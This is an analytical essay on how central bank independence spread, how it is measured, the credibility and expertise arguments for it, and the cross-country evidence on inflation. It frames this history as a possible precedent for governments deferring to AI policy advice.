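# Central Bank Independence as a Precedent for Deferring to AI Policy Advice

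## What central bank independence is and how it spread

A central bank is the public institution that issues a country's money and sets the short-term interest rate on which other banks base their own lending rates. It is independent if it makes those decisions without taking instructions from the government. *In Defense of Central Bank Independence against its Enthusiasts* (González-Páramo, 2024) counts only five central banks that had much independence before 1980: those of West Germany, Switzerland, Austria, Denmark and the United States. *Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World* (Garriga, 2025) finds that most of the world's central banks have been independent by law since the end of the 1990s.

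The spread of central bank independence is a possible precedent for how governments might come to treat advice from artificial intelligence. Elected politicians gave up a power that could help them win elections and handed it to specialists whose reasoning few voters could check. Dozens of countries did this within about ten years, while competing with one another for investment. If AI systems come to give better policy advice than officials do, a government that ignores the advice might likewise fear falling behind rivals that follow it. Central bank reform formally delegated decisions to another body, but reliance on AI advice would more probably begin as deference, with officials routinely following the advice while keeping the legal right to reject it.

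### What a central bank controls

When a central bank raises its interest rate, commercial banks pay more for the money they borrow from one another and pass the cost on in mortgages and business loans. Households and firms then borrow and spend less. Firms that sell less hire fewer people and find it harder to raise prices, so inflation falls. A rate cut has the opposite effects. Jobs and output usually respond first, and prices respond some time later.

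Because of that delay, a government that controls the interest rate can cut it a year before an election, benefit from the extra jobs during the campaign and leave the inflation for afterwards. It can also have the central bank lend cheaply to the treasury or steer credit towards favoured industries. González-Páramo lists these as reasons why voters and investors doubt a government's promise of stable prices. Economists call the extra inflation that results from such doubts the inflation bias.

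There are several kinds of central bank independence, and much of the argument about it depends on distinguishing them. Legal independence is what the central bank's statute provides, while actual independence is how far politicians leave the bank alone in practice. A bank with instrument independence can set interest rates as it sees fit to reach a target that somebody else has chosen, while a bank with goal independence also chooses the target. The Bank of England has only instrument independence, since the British government sets its inflation target. The European Central Bank (ECB) has somewhat more freedom because, although a treaty commits it to price stability, it decides what rate of inflation counts as stable.

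### The setting

From the end of the Second World War until the early 1970s, most Western governments held their currencies at fixed rates against the US dollar. This limited inflation without relying on central bank law, because a government that let prices rise much faster than its trading partners did would run down its foreign currency reserves and eventually have to devalue in public. In 1973 the major economies let their currencies float, which removed this constraint. Oil prices quadrupled within a year. Annual inflation passed 10 per cent in the United States and 20 per cent in Britain during the 1970s, and in many countries it stayed high into the 1980s.

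Governments also began to lift their controls on moving money across borders, which let investors leave a country whose currency they expected to lose value. *Trends in central bank independence* (Romelli, 2024) follows earlier work by the economist Alex Cukierman in naming chronic inflation and open capital markets as the global drivers of reform. Governments wanted a remedy for inflation, and once investors could move their money freely, governments also had a reason to advertise the remedy they had chosen.

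### Scoring a charter

Most researchers measure the spread of central bank independence with a score that Cukierman published with Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti in 1992, called the Cukierman index in this report. A coder reads a central bank's charter and gives each of 16 features a value between 0 and 1, based on a list of possible answers. Four features concern the governor, one the bank's objectives, three how policy is made, and eight the bank's lending to the government. The coder averages each group using fixed weights, then combines the four averages using another set of weights.

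An invented charter shows the arithmetic.

| Group | Weight | What the invented charter provides | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | 0.20 | Five-year term; parliament appoints the governor and can dismiss him or her over policy; a second government post needs the executive's permission | 0.50 | 0.100 |
| Policy formulation | 0.15 | The bank makes monetary policy and has a role in the government's budget; ministers can overrule it through a set procedure, and it may protest | 0.60 | 0.090 |
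| Objectives | 0.15 | Price stability, alongside other goals that do not conflict with it | 0.60 | 0.090 |
| Limits on lending to government | 0.50 | Loans only up to a fixed ceiling and on terms set in law; no buying of bonds directly from the government | 0.67 | 0.335 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | 0.615 |

This bank's score of 0.615 is close to the world average, which has stayed between 0.58 and 0.60 since 2010 in Garriga's data, even though ministers can overrule the bank. In the policy group, it scores only 0.2 on who wins a dispute, which counts for half, but it gets full marks on the other two features, which count for a quarter each, so its group score is 0.60.

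The weights have a larger effect. If parliament amended the invented charter to take away the bank's entire role in monetary policy, the score would fall only to 0.525. If parliament instead kept that role but removed every limit on lending to the government, the score would fall to 0.28. Weighting lending heavily makes sense, since governments that pay their bills with new money have caused most of history's worst inflations. But it means that half of the index measures limits on lending rather than who sets interest rates.

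The index's single item on objectives measures commitment to low inflation more than independence. A charter that names price stability as the bank's only goal scores 0.8, or 1 if the bank also has the last word in a conflict with the government. A charter that adds a potentially conflicting goal, such as full employment, scores 0.4. The narrower mandate scores higher even though it leaves the bank with less choice about what to aim for.

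### Whether the statute matters

James Forder, an economist at Balliol College, Oxford, objects to measuring central bank independence by scoring statutes. His working paper *Traps in the Measurement of Independence and Accountability of Central Banks* argues that policy depends on how central bankers and politicians behave, that their incentives do not come from the statute, and that the statute "may be wholly irrelevant". If he is right, reading the law that enacts a reform cannot show whether the reform will work.

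A central bank's legal independence can differ from its independence in practice. According to the Mercatus Center's *The Myth of Central Bank Independence*, the Bank of Japan had a low score for legal independence before its 1998 reform but considerable actual freedom, while the US Federal Reserve has less freedom than its high score implies. Researchers have tried to measure actual independence by counting how often governors lose their jobs. But Romelli (2022), in *The Political Economy of Reforms in Central Bank Design*, points out that these counts ignore why a governor left and overlook the rest of the board. Low turnover can also mislead, because a governor who always obeys the finance minister may stay for a very long time.

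Measures of independence can differ even when they are based on statutes. The Cukierman index and its main rival, which Vittorio Grilli, Donato Masciandaro and Guido Tabellini published in 1991, share only nine features. Garriga found that her scores had a correlation of 0.91 with Cukierman's originals and 0.75 with Romelli's. These correlations are high, but a result from one dataset may still not hold in another.

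González-Páramo accepts that economists want to know about actual independence, but he defends the legal measures because he thinks the law is the main determinant of a bank's freedom in practice and because it records what legislators intended. The second reason seems safer. Forder's objection seriously weakens any claim that a higher score causes lower inflation, but it matters much less to a study of how reform spread, which aims to explain why the laws were passed. If governments passed similar laws and then went on treating their central banks as before, that would itself be a clue to why they passed them. The objection matters more for AI advice, because an official who routinely accepts a model's recommendation changes no statute, so only conduct could be scored.

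### How many countries, and when

The best-known count of reforms is in *Globalization Pressures and the State* (2005), by the sociologists Simone Polillo and Mauro Guillén. According to Romelli's summary, it records 60 reforms across 91 countries from 1989 to 2000, or about five a year. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti had found only 35 in about 70 countries over the four decades up to 1989, or less than one a year.

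Newer datasets still show the surge of the 1990s, but the pattern around it is much less tidy. Garriga has coded the central bank laws of 192 countries from 1970 to 2023 and finds 426 reforms that affected a feature of the Cukierman index. Of these, 345 raised the score and 74 lowered it. The table below breaks the reforms down by decade, and its last column gives the chance that a given country passed such a reform in a given year.

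| Period | Reforms | Share of country-years with a reform |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 67 | 5.4% |
| 1980s | 43 | 2.9% |
| 1990s | 142 | 7.9% |
| 2000s | 90 | 4.8% |
| 2010s | 63 | 3.3% |
| 2020–2023 | 21 | 2.8% |

Garriga counts 110 reforms in the 1970s and 1980s, three times as many as Cukierman's team found over a period twice as long. She includes any law that changes a scored feature, however slightly and in either direction, and she covers many small and poor countries that earlier researchers left out. Romelli points out that earlier studies also tended to compare a country's score at two distant dates, and so missed changes in between. Reforms still peak in the 1990s in the newer data, but they were not rare before then.

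Garriga also notes that most reforms of the 1990s took place in newly independent or democratising countries. The politicians who wrote central bank laws for Estonia or Ukraine in the early 1990s were building a state and had no long habit of controlling interest rates. The Western European cases are a better test of whether governments will give up a power they already use, because British and French finance ministers did have that habit.

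Romelli's count covers 155 countries from 1923 to September 2023. He uses a broader index of 42 features, which adds some such as the bank's control of its own budget, and finds 370 reforms, of which 279 increased independence and 91 reduced it. Central bank laws changed more than 2,000 times over the century, so most amendments did not change independence. The yearly number of reforms peaked in 1998, when the ECB took over monetary policy for the countries adopting the euro. Romelli also recalculated the Cukierman index for his own sample. The average was 0.41 in the 1980s, barely above its 1950s level, then rose to 0.49 in the 1990s, 0.60 in the 2000s and 0.68 for 2018 to 2023.

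That rise tends to overstate how many separate decisions produced it. In 2010, a single reform of the Central Bank of West African States, which serves eight countries, raised the bank's score on Romelli's index from 0.36 to 0.81. This brought the average for low-income countries almost level with that of rich ones.

Scholars disagree about when the wave ended. Forder (2022), in *The fallacies of central bank independence*, calls the change an extraordinarily rapid global revolution and puts its practical end at the Bank of England Act of 1998. That is about right for Western Europe and North America, but governments elsewhere kept legislating. Garriga counts 174 reforms since 2000, 42 of which lowered the overall independence score, with some of the largest net falls in Venezuela, Ecuador and Belarus. Romelli sees a lull from 2010 to 2015 and then a recovery, with 35 increases in independence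 and only seven reductions since 2016. By Garriga's scoring, Japan, India and Australia still had no legally independent central bank at the end of 2023.

### Why so many at once

Scholars have proposed four main forces:

- Credibility: a government that cannot persuade the public it will keep inflation low hands the decision to someone the public will believe.
- Investors: governments competing for foreign capital adopt independence to reassure the people who buy their bonds.
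- Conditionality: a lender such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF), or a union such as the euro area, requires the reform in exchange for money or membership.
- Imitation: governments copy neighbours and peers without separate proof that the practice will work at home.

González-Páramo adds two motives from domestic politics. A government that expects to lose office can use an independent bank to constrain its successor, and a government in trouble can blame the bank.

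These explanations can all be true of the same country, but they predict different patterns of adoption. If governments made their central banks independent to gain credibility, the countries with the worst inflation should have moved first. If they did it to attract investors, the first should have been those most in need of foreign money. If conditionality was the cause, reforms should follow loan agreements and applications for membership. Imitation is harder to identify, because neighbouring countries often have similar inflation and the same lenders and investors. A cluster of reforms in one region may be diffusion, in which one state's adoption makes the next more likely, or it may be several governments responding separately to the same pressure.

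## The credibility argument for giving up control of interest rates

Economists usually defend central bank independence by arguing that governments may not keep their promises of low inflation. A government may sincerely want low inflation and announce it, but once people believe the announcement, its best course may change. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if a government would choose it in advance but abandon it once other people had acted on it. González-Páramo describes time inconsistency as the basic economic rationale for independence.

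Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrated the credibility problem with the example of houses on a flood plain. Suppose a government doesn't want anyone to build there and announces that it will never pay for dams. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But they know that once a town stands on the plain, the government will prefer building dams to letting the town flood, so they build the houses, and the army's engineers build the dams. Patents pose the same problem. Once somebody has invented a product, the public does best if the government cancels the patent and lets every firm make it, but a government that did this would soon see few new inventions. Kydland and Prescott noted that hardly anyone would recommend such a patent policy, yet economists routinely advised governments to run the economy this way, by choosing whatever was best in the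 current situation.

Kydland and Prescott assumed that the government in these examples shares the public's goals, knows exactly what its policies will do and takes the whole future into account. In *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (2003), Nancy Stokey found the result surprising because it holds even when all households are identical, so there is no conflict of interest to exploit. The background paper for Kydland and Prescott's 2004 Nobel Prize applies the same reasoning to both taxes and monetary policy.

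### The inflation bias in numbers

Kydland and Prescott made their case about inflation with a diagram. A version with numbers is easier to follow. Suppose that a government wants to keep the following loss as small as possible:

L = ½[π² + λ(y − k)²]

Here π is inflation in per cent, and y is output, measured as a percentage above or below its normal level. The government would like output to be k per cent above normal, and λ is the weight it puts on output relative to inflation. Squaring both terms makes large misses much worse than small ones. Output depends on inflation as follows:

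y = π − πᵉ + s

πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed this year's wages, and s, which is zero for now, is a shock such as a jump in oil prices. If prices rise faster than expected, wages buy less than workers bargained for, so labour becomes cheaper for firms and they hire more. If people foresaw the inflation, wages already reflect it and output stays at its normal level.

Let λ be 0.5 and k be 4. The value of k matters most because the argument requires a government that wants more output than the economy normally produces. Barro and Gordon justify this assumption in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983) by pointing out that income taxes and unemployment benefits discourage work, so normal output may be lower than even a well-meaning government would like.

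Suppose the government promises zero inflation and the public believes it. If the government keeps its word, inflation and output are both zero and the loss is ½ × 0.5 × 16 = 4. But because wages are now fixed, the government can do better by letting inflation rise to 1.33 per cent, which raises output by the same amount and cuts the loss to 2.67.

The public can also work this out, so it will not keep expecting zero. With these numbers, the government's preferred inflation rate is always (πᵉ + 4)/3. If people expect 1 per cent, it will choose 1.67, and if they expect 3 per cent, it will choose 2.33. The government's choice matches expectations only when people expect 2 per cent, so expectations settle there. The loss is then ½(4 + 8) = 6.

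| What happens | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public believes the promise and the government keeps it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |
| The public believes the promise and the government breaks it | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| The public expects the government to inflate, and it does | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6.00 |
| The public expects the government to inflate, and it does not | 2 | 0 | −2 | 9.00 |

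The 2 per cent is the inflation bias, which in general equals λ × k and brings no benefit. In a companion paper, *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy*, Barro and Gordon (1983) also found that inflation is too high on average while unemployment is no lower than it would otherwise have been. The last row of the table shows why the government cannot solve the problem simply by delivering zero inflation for a year. When people expect 2 per cent inflation and get zero, wages are too high, firms cut jobs, and the loss rises to 9.

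Extra jobs are only one possible reason for a government to want surprise inflation. Barro and Gordon point out that it also reduces the real value of government debt. The United States owed about $1 trillion in 1981, so one unexpected percentage point of inflation would have saved the treasury about $10 billion, more than the roughly $8 billion the Federal Reserve raised by creating money in that whole year.

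### What a reputation can do

A government that will face the public again next year has a reason to keep its word. In Barro and Gordon's model, people who catch the government cheating expect the full inflation bias for one year and then trust it again. With the numbers above, cheating reduces this year's loss from 4 to 2.67, a gain of 1.33, but raises next year's loss from 4 to 6. The government will therefore keep its promise if it gives next year's loss at least two-thirds of the weight it gives this year's. A finance minister who has an even chance of losing office within the year, and doesn't care what happens under a successor, gives next year's loss only half the weight and so will cheat.

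Reputation works less well under Barro and Gordon's own formula. They treat the benefit of a surprise as proportional to its size, which makes the gain from cheating equal to the loss a year later. If politicians are at all impatient, the public won't believe a promise of zero inflation, and inflation ends up somewhere between zero and the full bias. Barro and Gordon also accept that the result depends on how long the public stays suspicious after being cheated, which the theory doesn't determine. Reputation can reduce the bias without any change in the law, but the size of the reduction depends on how far ahead politicians look.

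### Handing the decision to somebody else

In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. Suppose society's λ is still 0.5, but it gives control of interest rates to a banker whose λ is 0.1. The public knows that this banker has little to gain from surprise inflation, so expected inflation falls to 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 per cent. Judged by society's weights, the loss is ½(0.16 + 8) = 4.08, nearly as low as under a promise of zero inflation that everybody believes.

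The drawback of appointing a conservative banker appears when a bad shock hits the economy. Suppose a shock of −3 hits output after people have agreed wages. A government in charge of its own interest rates would let inflation rise from 2 to 3 per cent, and output would fall by 2 per cent. The conservative banker lets inflation rise only from 0.4 to 0.67 per cent, and output falls by 2.73 per cent. The extra 0.73 per cent of output is lost because the banker cares less about jobs.

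Rogoff concluded that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation, and the example supports this. If shocks of +3 and −3 are equally likely, society's average loss is 7.5 under the government, 6.25 under a banker who ignores output, and 5.98 under the conservative banker. Shocks would have to reach about 6.6 per cent of output in a typical year before society did better under the government than under the conservative banker.

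Carl Walsh's *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (1995) proposes changing the banker's incentives but not the banker's preferences. The banker shares society's goals but is penalized for each percentage point of inflation. With these numbers the right penalty is 2 units of loss per point, or λ × k. When people expect zero inflation, this equals the benefit per point of the extra output from a first small rise in prices, so the penalty exactly cancels the temptation to inflate. Because the penalty is the same for every point of inflation, it does not discourage the banker from cushioning a shock. After a shock of −3, the banker lets inflation rise to 1 per cent and output falls by 2 per cent.

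| Who sets interest rates | Average inflation | Output after a shock of −3 | Society's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 2.0 | −2.00 | 7.50 |
| Conservative banker (λ = 0.1) | 0.4 | −2.73 | 5.98 |
| Banker who ignores output (λ = 0) | 0 | −3.00 | 6.25 |
| Banker under Walsh's contract | 0 | −2.00 | 5.50 |

Walsh's contract works best in theory, and the penalty does not have to be financial. Romer and Romer (1997), in *Institutions for Monetary Stability*, mention loss of prestige and removal from office as alternatives. But the government that wanted the extra jobs would normally have to impose the penalty. For example, a minister who had benefited from a pre-election boom would have to punish the governor who created it.

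### Taking the power back

McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, argued that contracts between governments and central banks do not remove the temptation to break promises but "merely relocate it". A government that cannot commit itself to low inflation has no obvious way to commit itself to leaving its central bank alone. Forder made the same point in 1998, as *On the Impossibility of Central Bank Independence* notes in its own critique. Appointing a conservative banker does not remove the temptation either. If the public expects inflation of 0.4 per cent, a government that suddenly overrode the banker would choose 1.47 per cent and cut its loss from 4.08 to 3.23, a gain of 0.85. After a shock of −3 the gain would be 2.41, nearly three times as large. The temptation to take back control is therefore strongest in a recession, when the banker is least popular.

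Delegation can therefore make a promise credible only if the government would lose more than it gained by taking the power back. Defenders of independence have offered several reasons to think it would.

Giordani and Spagnolo, in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, replied to McCallum that political institutions can slow a change to the arrangement, reduce the gain from it or prevent it. Delay is especially effective because the government gains only if the higher inflation is a surprise. If it needs six months to amend the central bank's statute, unions and firms will see the bill, expect higher inflation and build it into wages before the law passes. They would get no such warning if a minister phoned a governor who had no legal protection.

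How hard it is to take back control of interest rates also depends on how many people have to agree. A government with a disciplined majority in a single chamber can repeal a statute quickly, while a coalition in a federal state may be unable to repeal it at all. *The Politics of Central Bank Independence* (Fernández-Albertos, 2015), a review of the political science, reports Susanne Lohmann's finding that the actual independence of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, depended on how many politically different bodies would have had to approve a change. The bank's statute did not guarantee its independence, since Chancellor Helmut Schmidt threatened to use his majority in parliament to change the statute.

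Publicity also discourages governments from interfering with an independent central bank, at least in some countries. According to Fernández-Albertos, Lawrence Broz argued that investors will trust an independent central bank where politics is open, because they can see interference when it happens. Where politics is opaque, a government can gain credibility more easily by fixing its exchange rate, because anybody can observe a devaluation. A government caught interfering also loses its reputation, which is the deterrent in Barro and Gordon's model.

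These replies weaken McCallum's objection but do not refute it. They show that a law can discourage governments from breaking promises, and that the strength of this effect varies from country to country. But if delegation works because of constitutional obstacles and public scrutiny, a government in a country that has neither should gain little credibility from copying another country's central bank law.

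### Whether real governments face this trap

McCallum also objected to the model's assumption that whoever sets interest rates without a binding rule will inevitably keep trying to push output above normal. He argued that a central bank can respond to booms and recessions without creating too much money on average. In the example, a banker who aims for normal output, so that k is zero, has no inflation bias and still cushions shocks as society would wish, without being unusually conservative or facing a penalty. But a sensible finance minister could do the same, so if McCallum is right, the case for taking the decision away from ministers must rest on something else, such as the pressure of elections.

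Kydland and Prescott acknowledged that economists had not settled whether people forecast inflation as accurately as the theory requires. One test had supported this assumption, but another, using direct measures of expectations, had found systematic errors. They replied that their argument requires only that policy be partly predictable. That is reasonable, although the size of the inflation bias still depends on how quickly expectations respond.

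Romer and Romer collected mixed evidence on the mechanism. Surprise inflation weakens the currency, which does more harm in a country that trades heavily, so governments there should have less reason to attempt it. Two studies from the early 1990s did find lower inflation in more open economies. But many countries had achieved low inflation without any special arrangement, and governments deal with similar temptations over patents and taxes on capital without handing them to independent agencies. A credible promise of low inflation should also lower wage demands quickly, which reduces the output lost while inflation comes down. New Zealand made strong commitments to low inflation in the late 1980s, but Guy Debelle found that they did little to reduce this loss.

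Cross-country studies test whether independent central banks delivered lower inflation. A correlation would not by itself confirm the credibility argument, since experts might also have kept inflation down simply by knowing more.

### Not knowing what to do

The idea of a central bank under expert control is much older than the theory of time inconsistency. In 1913, John Maynard Keynes wrote about a possible central bank for India, which he wanted to be privately owned as a "bulwark against some kinds of political pressure". He wanted experts to run it because the work was technically difficult, though the state would keep ultimate responsibility. *On the Impossibility of Central Bank Independence* traces the idea from Keynes to the Brussels Financial Conference of 1920, whose delegates resolved that governments should free their central banks from political pressure.

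In the credibility model, politicians know the right policy but the public cannot trust them to carry it out, while the case for expertise is that politicians don't know the right policy. Romer and Romer call the two arguments "very different" and think economists have paid too much attention to the problem of trust. They argue that an important reason for the high inflation of the 1970s was that policymakers believed, on the best evidence then available, that accepting more inflation could permanently lower unemployment.

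Policymakers have sometimes lacked knowledge that others had. The Federal Reserve's governors did little as American banks failed in the early 1930s, which Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz blamed on the governors' inexperience. In 1986 Brazil tried to end inflation with wage and price controls alone. In 1992 and 1993 the head of Russia's central bank, Viktor Gerashchenko, believed that issuing more money to state enterprises would lower inflation by increasing the supply of goods, but prices soared.

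Gerashchenko ran a central bank, so putting an institution in charge does not guarantee expertise. These case histories are also weaker evidence against the credibility argument than Romer and Romer suggest. A minister who would benefit from an expansion has a strong motive to believe the economists who recommend one, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether he believes them because it suits him or because he is honestly mistaken. Still, Romer and Romer usefully point out that demands for easier money usually reach the central bank from outside, from politicians and voters who seem to have overlooked the later inflation, whereas in the model the policymaker has calculated it exactly.

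The two reasons for delegating, lack of trust and lack of knowledge, lead to different institutions. Society can address a lack of trust by handing interest rates to someone who dislikes inflation more than most people do, or by writing a strict rule that leaves nothing to judgement. If the problem is knowledge, society wants a person who shares its goals and is better at achieving them, and a strict rule could be dangerous because it would lock in the errors of its time. Romer and Romer imagine that experts might have adopted a rule to supply more money during booms in the 1920s, to aim at low unemployment in the 1950s or 1960s, or to fix the growth of the money supply in the 1970s. They think any of these rules would probably have done great harm. For the same reason, they want central bankers to have goal independence as well as instrument independence, so that new knowledge can change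 the target too.

Deferring to advice, whether from a human expert or an AI system, is enough for a politician who merely lacks knowledge. The politician in the credibility model gains nothing from advice because he already knows what the adviser would tell him. He needs to lose the power to act, or at least face a heavy penalty for using it. Advice therefore can't solve a problem of trust, or replace delegation, unless rejecting it is so embarrassing that it works as a penalty.

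Even a well-informed politician has a reason to ignore good advice, because voters feel the pain of higher interest rates at once and the benefit of stable prices only slowly. Romer and Romer propose a board of trustees with long terms that would appoint policymakers to short terms. A president could not replace most of the trustees before facing re-election. The short terms would let the trustees review policymakers often and quickly dismiss any who proved incompetent.

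### Which decisions suit unelected experts

Most difficult public decisions still belong to elected politicians. *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2007) offers a theory of which decisions should go to unelected officials instead. In its model, a policy's result is the sum of the policymaker's ability, effort and luck, and outsiders see only the result. A senior official wants to look talented to future employers and professional peers, so every improvement in the result helps. A politician wants to be re-elected, so the result only has to beat what voters would expect from a replacement.

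How hard an official and a politician work depends on how much ability varies. Suppose, in Alesina and Tabellini's formulas, that both value their careers equally and luck has a variance of 1. When ability has a variance of 0.25, an extra unit of effort is worth 0.20 to the official and 0.36 to the politician. When ability has a variance of 4, the figures are 0.80 and 0.18. If some people are far better at a task than others, a good result is strong evidence of talent, so the official works hard to get one. The politician has less reason to, because the election then depends mainly on talent, which effort cannot change. This result does not require the official to be cleverer than the politician. Specialists can also judge a colleague's technical work better than voters can, which strengthens the case for officials.

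Interest rates seem to fit this description, and Alesina and Tabellini use the central banker as their clearest example of such an official. Foreign policy fits less well. It is also difficult and abilities differ widely, so the model implies that officials should run it, but elected leaders often do. Alesina and Tabellini look for the explanation in considerations the model leaves out. In the earlier working-paper version of *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, they gave reasons to prefer a politician, including that the public's wishes may change, or that a decision may need co-ordinating with other policies and may create losers whom the government should compensate. Officials do better where time inconsistency is a problem or where a small, powerful group has a great deal at stake.

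Monetary policy meets some of these conditions better than others. A rise in interest rates hurts people with mortgages and helps people with savings, and a central bank has no budget to compensate anyone. Fernández-Albertos argues that this makes central banks unavoidably political, however technical their work. Palley (2019), in *Central Bank Independence*, goes further and regards independence as a way to entrench neoliberal interests. One can doubt that motive and still accept that calling a decision technical does not settle who should bear its costs.

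The theory also helps to explain why politicians might be willing to give up interest rates in particular. Alesina and Tabellini imagine a politician dividing a cake among three voters. He needs the support of only two, so he gives them half each and the third nothing. Voters behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing which of the three they would be, would prefer an official instructed to divide the cake equally. The politician would never agree, because he would lose his means of building a majority. Taxes and public spending also suffer from time inconsistency, so if credibility were the only consideration, we would expect governments to have created independent tax authorities as well as independent central banks. They have almost never done so. Mark Hallerberg, whose work Fernández-Albertos reviews, notes that a government can target public spending at the voters it needs much more precisely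 than it can target an interest rate. Parties in a coalition, each with its own supporters to reward, therefore have good reason to keep control of the budget and can give up monetary policy more easily.

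## Cross-country studies of independence and inflation

When governments began to rewrite their central bank laws around 1990, the main evidence that independence reduced inflation came from comparisons between countries. Economists scored each central bank's statute for independence and found that, among rich countries, those with higher scores had lower inflation. It is much less clear that independence caused the lower inflation, or that a government could get the same result by copying the law.

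### Low inflation at no visible cost

Grilli, Masciandaro and Tabellini, who built the main rival to the Cukierman index, published one of the first of these comparisons in 1991. They covered 18 industrial countries between 1950 and 1989 and scored two kinds of central bank independence. Political independence was a bank's ability to choose its aims without government influence, judged from facts such as who appointed the governor and whether ministers had to approve decisions. Economic independence was a bank's freedom to use its tools, and depended mostly on how easily the government could make the bank finance government deficits. According to the summary in Campillo and Miron's *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?* (1997), higher scores of both kinds went with lower inflation. Membership of the European Monetary System, which limited swings between European currencies, made no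 clear difference.

Alesina and Summers (1993) charted the same relationship in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, and the St. Louis Fed's *Central Bank Independence and Inflation* still reprints the chart. They scored the independence of central banks in 16 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, from 1 to 4 by averaging two earlier indexes. Germany and Switzerland, which both scored 4, had average inflation of about 3 per cent from 1955 to 1988. New Zealand, which scored 1, averaged 7.6 per cent, and Spain, which scored 1.5, averaged 8.5 per cent. The pattern also held for the years after 1973, when the major currencies were floating.

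A central bank that cares less about jobs may lower inflation but tolerate deeper recessions, as Rogoff's conservative banker does, though one free from political pressure may steady the economy by refusing to create a boom before an election. Alesina and Summers plotted their independence scores against economic growth and unemployment and found no pattern in either direction. Switzerland grew more slowly and erratically than the average country, but Germany did well with an equally independent bank, and France grew steadily with a much less independent one.

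Grilli, Masciandaro and Tabellini called an independent central bank almost "a free lunch". Levine and Mandilaras (2006) find it puzzling that independence appears to have no drawback. In their model, the drawback returns once every country has an independent central bank and economies become more closely connected. If they are right, the early studies may have measured an advantage that shrinks as other countries make their central banks independent.

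A chart of 16 countries can also miss an effect of independence on unemployment, because unemployment depends on many things besides the central bank. *Declarations Are Not Enough* (Posen, 1995) cites three studies of periods when governments were bringing inflation down, including *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (Debelle and Fischer, 1994), as evidence that countries with independent banks lost at least as many jobs in reducing inflation as other countries did, and apparently more. Like Debelle's finding for New Zealand, this fits poorly with the credibility argument, which implies that a trusted bank can reduce inflation with few job losses.

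### Where the law made no difference

The early comparisons included almost no poor countries. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) widened the sample to as many as 72 countries, 51 of them developing, and covered 1950 to 1989 in four periods of roughly a decade each. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti scored statutes and also counted how often each country changed its central bank governor. The table shows eight of their countries in the 1980s, with inflation converted from the logarithms they used into percentages.

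| Country | Legal independence | Changes of governor in the decade | Average yearly inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.69 | 1 | 3% |
| Switzerland | 0.64 | 2 | 3% |
| Japan | 0.18 | 3 | 3% |
| Belgium | 0.17 | 2 | 5% |
| Thailand | 0.27 | 1 | 6% |
| Peru | 0.43 | 3 | about 190% |
| Brazil | 0.21 | 8 | about 230% |
| Argentina | 0.40 | 10 | about 320% |

Statutory independence was about the same in developing and industrial countries, with a median score of 0.33 in one group and 0.34 in the other. A higher score went with lower inflation only in the industrial countries, where a score half a point higher, roughly the gap between Belgium and Germany, went with inflation about three percentage points lower. In developing countries, the estimated effect of the law was practically zero.

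The turnover of central bank governors did predict inflation in developing countries. Cukierman and colleagues estimated that if a country that replaced its governor every five years had inflation of 10 per cent, a similar country that replaced its governor every two years would have about 21 per cent. More than half of the developing countries changed governors more often than any industrial country did.

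The paper opens with a children's story in which Frog and Toad put their cookies on a high shelf to stop themselves eating them, but Toad remembers that they can climb the ladder. Legal protections for central banks can be bypassed too. Argentine law gave the governor a four-year term, but by custom governors always offered to resign when the government changed, or even when only the finance minister did, and they lasted about a year on average. Across all the countries studied, the length of a governor's legal term explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in actual turnover.

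The gap between law and practice could hide a real benefit of independence. If many countries ignore their statutes, legal independence scores are a poor guide to how central banks operate, and a study using them will find little effect even if actual independence lowers inflation. Measuring how often governors are replaced avoids this problem but creates another, because high inflation is itself a reason to dismiss a governor. Cukierman and colleagues therefore tested whether turnover in one decade predicted inflation in the next, and whether inflation predicted later turnover. They found both and concluded that turnover and inflation reinforce each other. Political instability could still have caused both, since a country can remain unstable for several decades.

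More recent work separates the dismissals by motive. *The Credibility Premium* (Alter, Bersch and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Bolhuis and colleagues, which found that politically motivated changes of governor raised both actual and expected inflation. This approach partly answers Romelli's complaint that turnover counts ignore why a governor left, although someone still has to decide which departures were political.

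Even the result for industrial countries depends on a few cases and on how researchers score them. Cukierman and colleagues' regression explained 34 per cent of the variation in inflation with Iceland included and 61 per cent without it. Japan had low inflation although its central bank's legal score was third from the bottom among industrial countries. Alesina and Summers, however, gave the bank 2.5 out of 4, more than they gave France or Britain. Cukierman and colleagues attributed Japan's low inflation to its finance ministry, which had great influence over the bank and an unusually strong dislike of inflation. The Mercatus Center calls the Japanese case the "Japan problem" and argues that attempts to solve it rely on factors like bureaucratic culture, which are hard to measure and don't appear in any statute.

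In industrial countries, the part of the index covering limits on lending to the government accounted for the whole result. Rules about the governor, the bank's objectives and who makes monetary policy added nothing significant. The statistics are therefore clearer evidence for stopping a government from paying its bills with new money than for letting experts set interest rates, although reformers often cited them for both.

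### Whether something else caused both

Alesina and Summers raised the possibility in their conclusion that low inflation and central bank independence have a common cause. Germans who remembered the hyperinflation of the 1920s might have wanted stable prices, and so wanted an independent bank. If so, a country that copied Germany's central bank law without sharing the German dislike of inflation would gain little.

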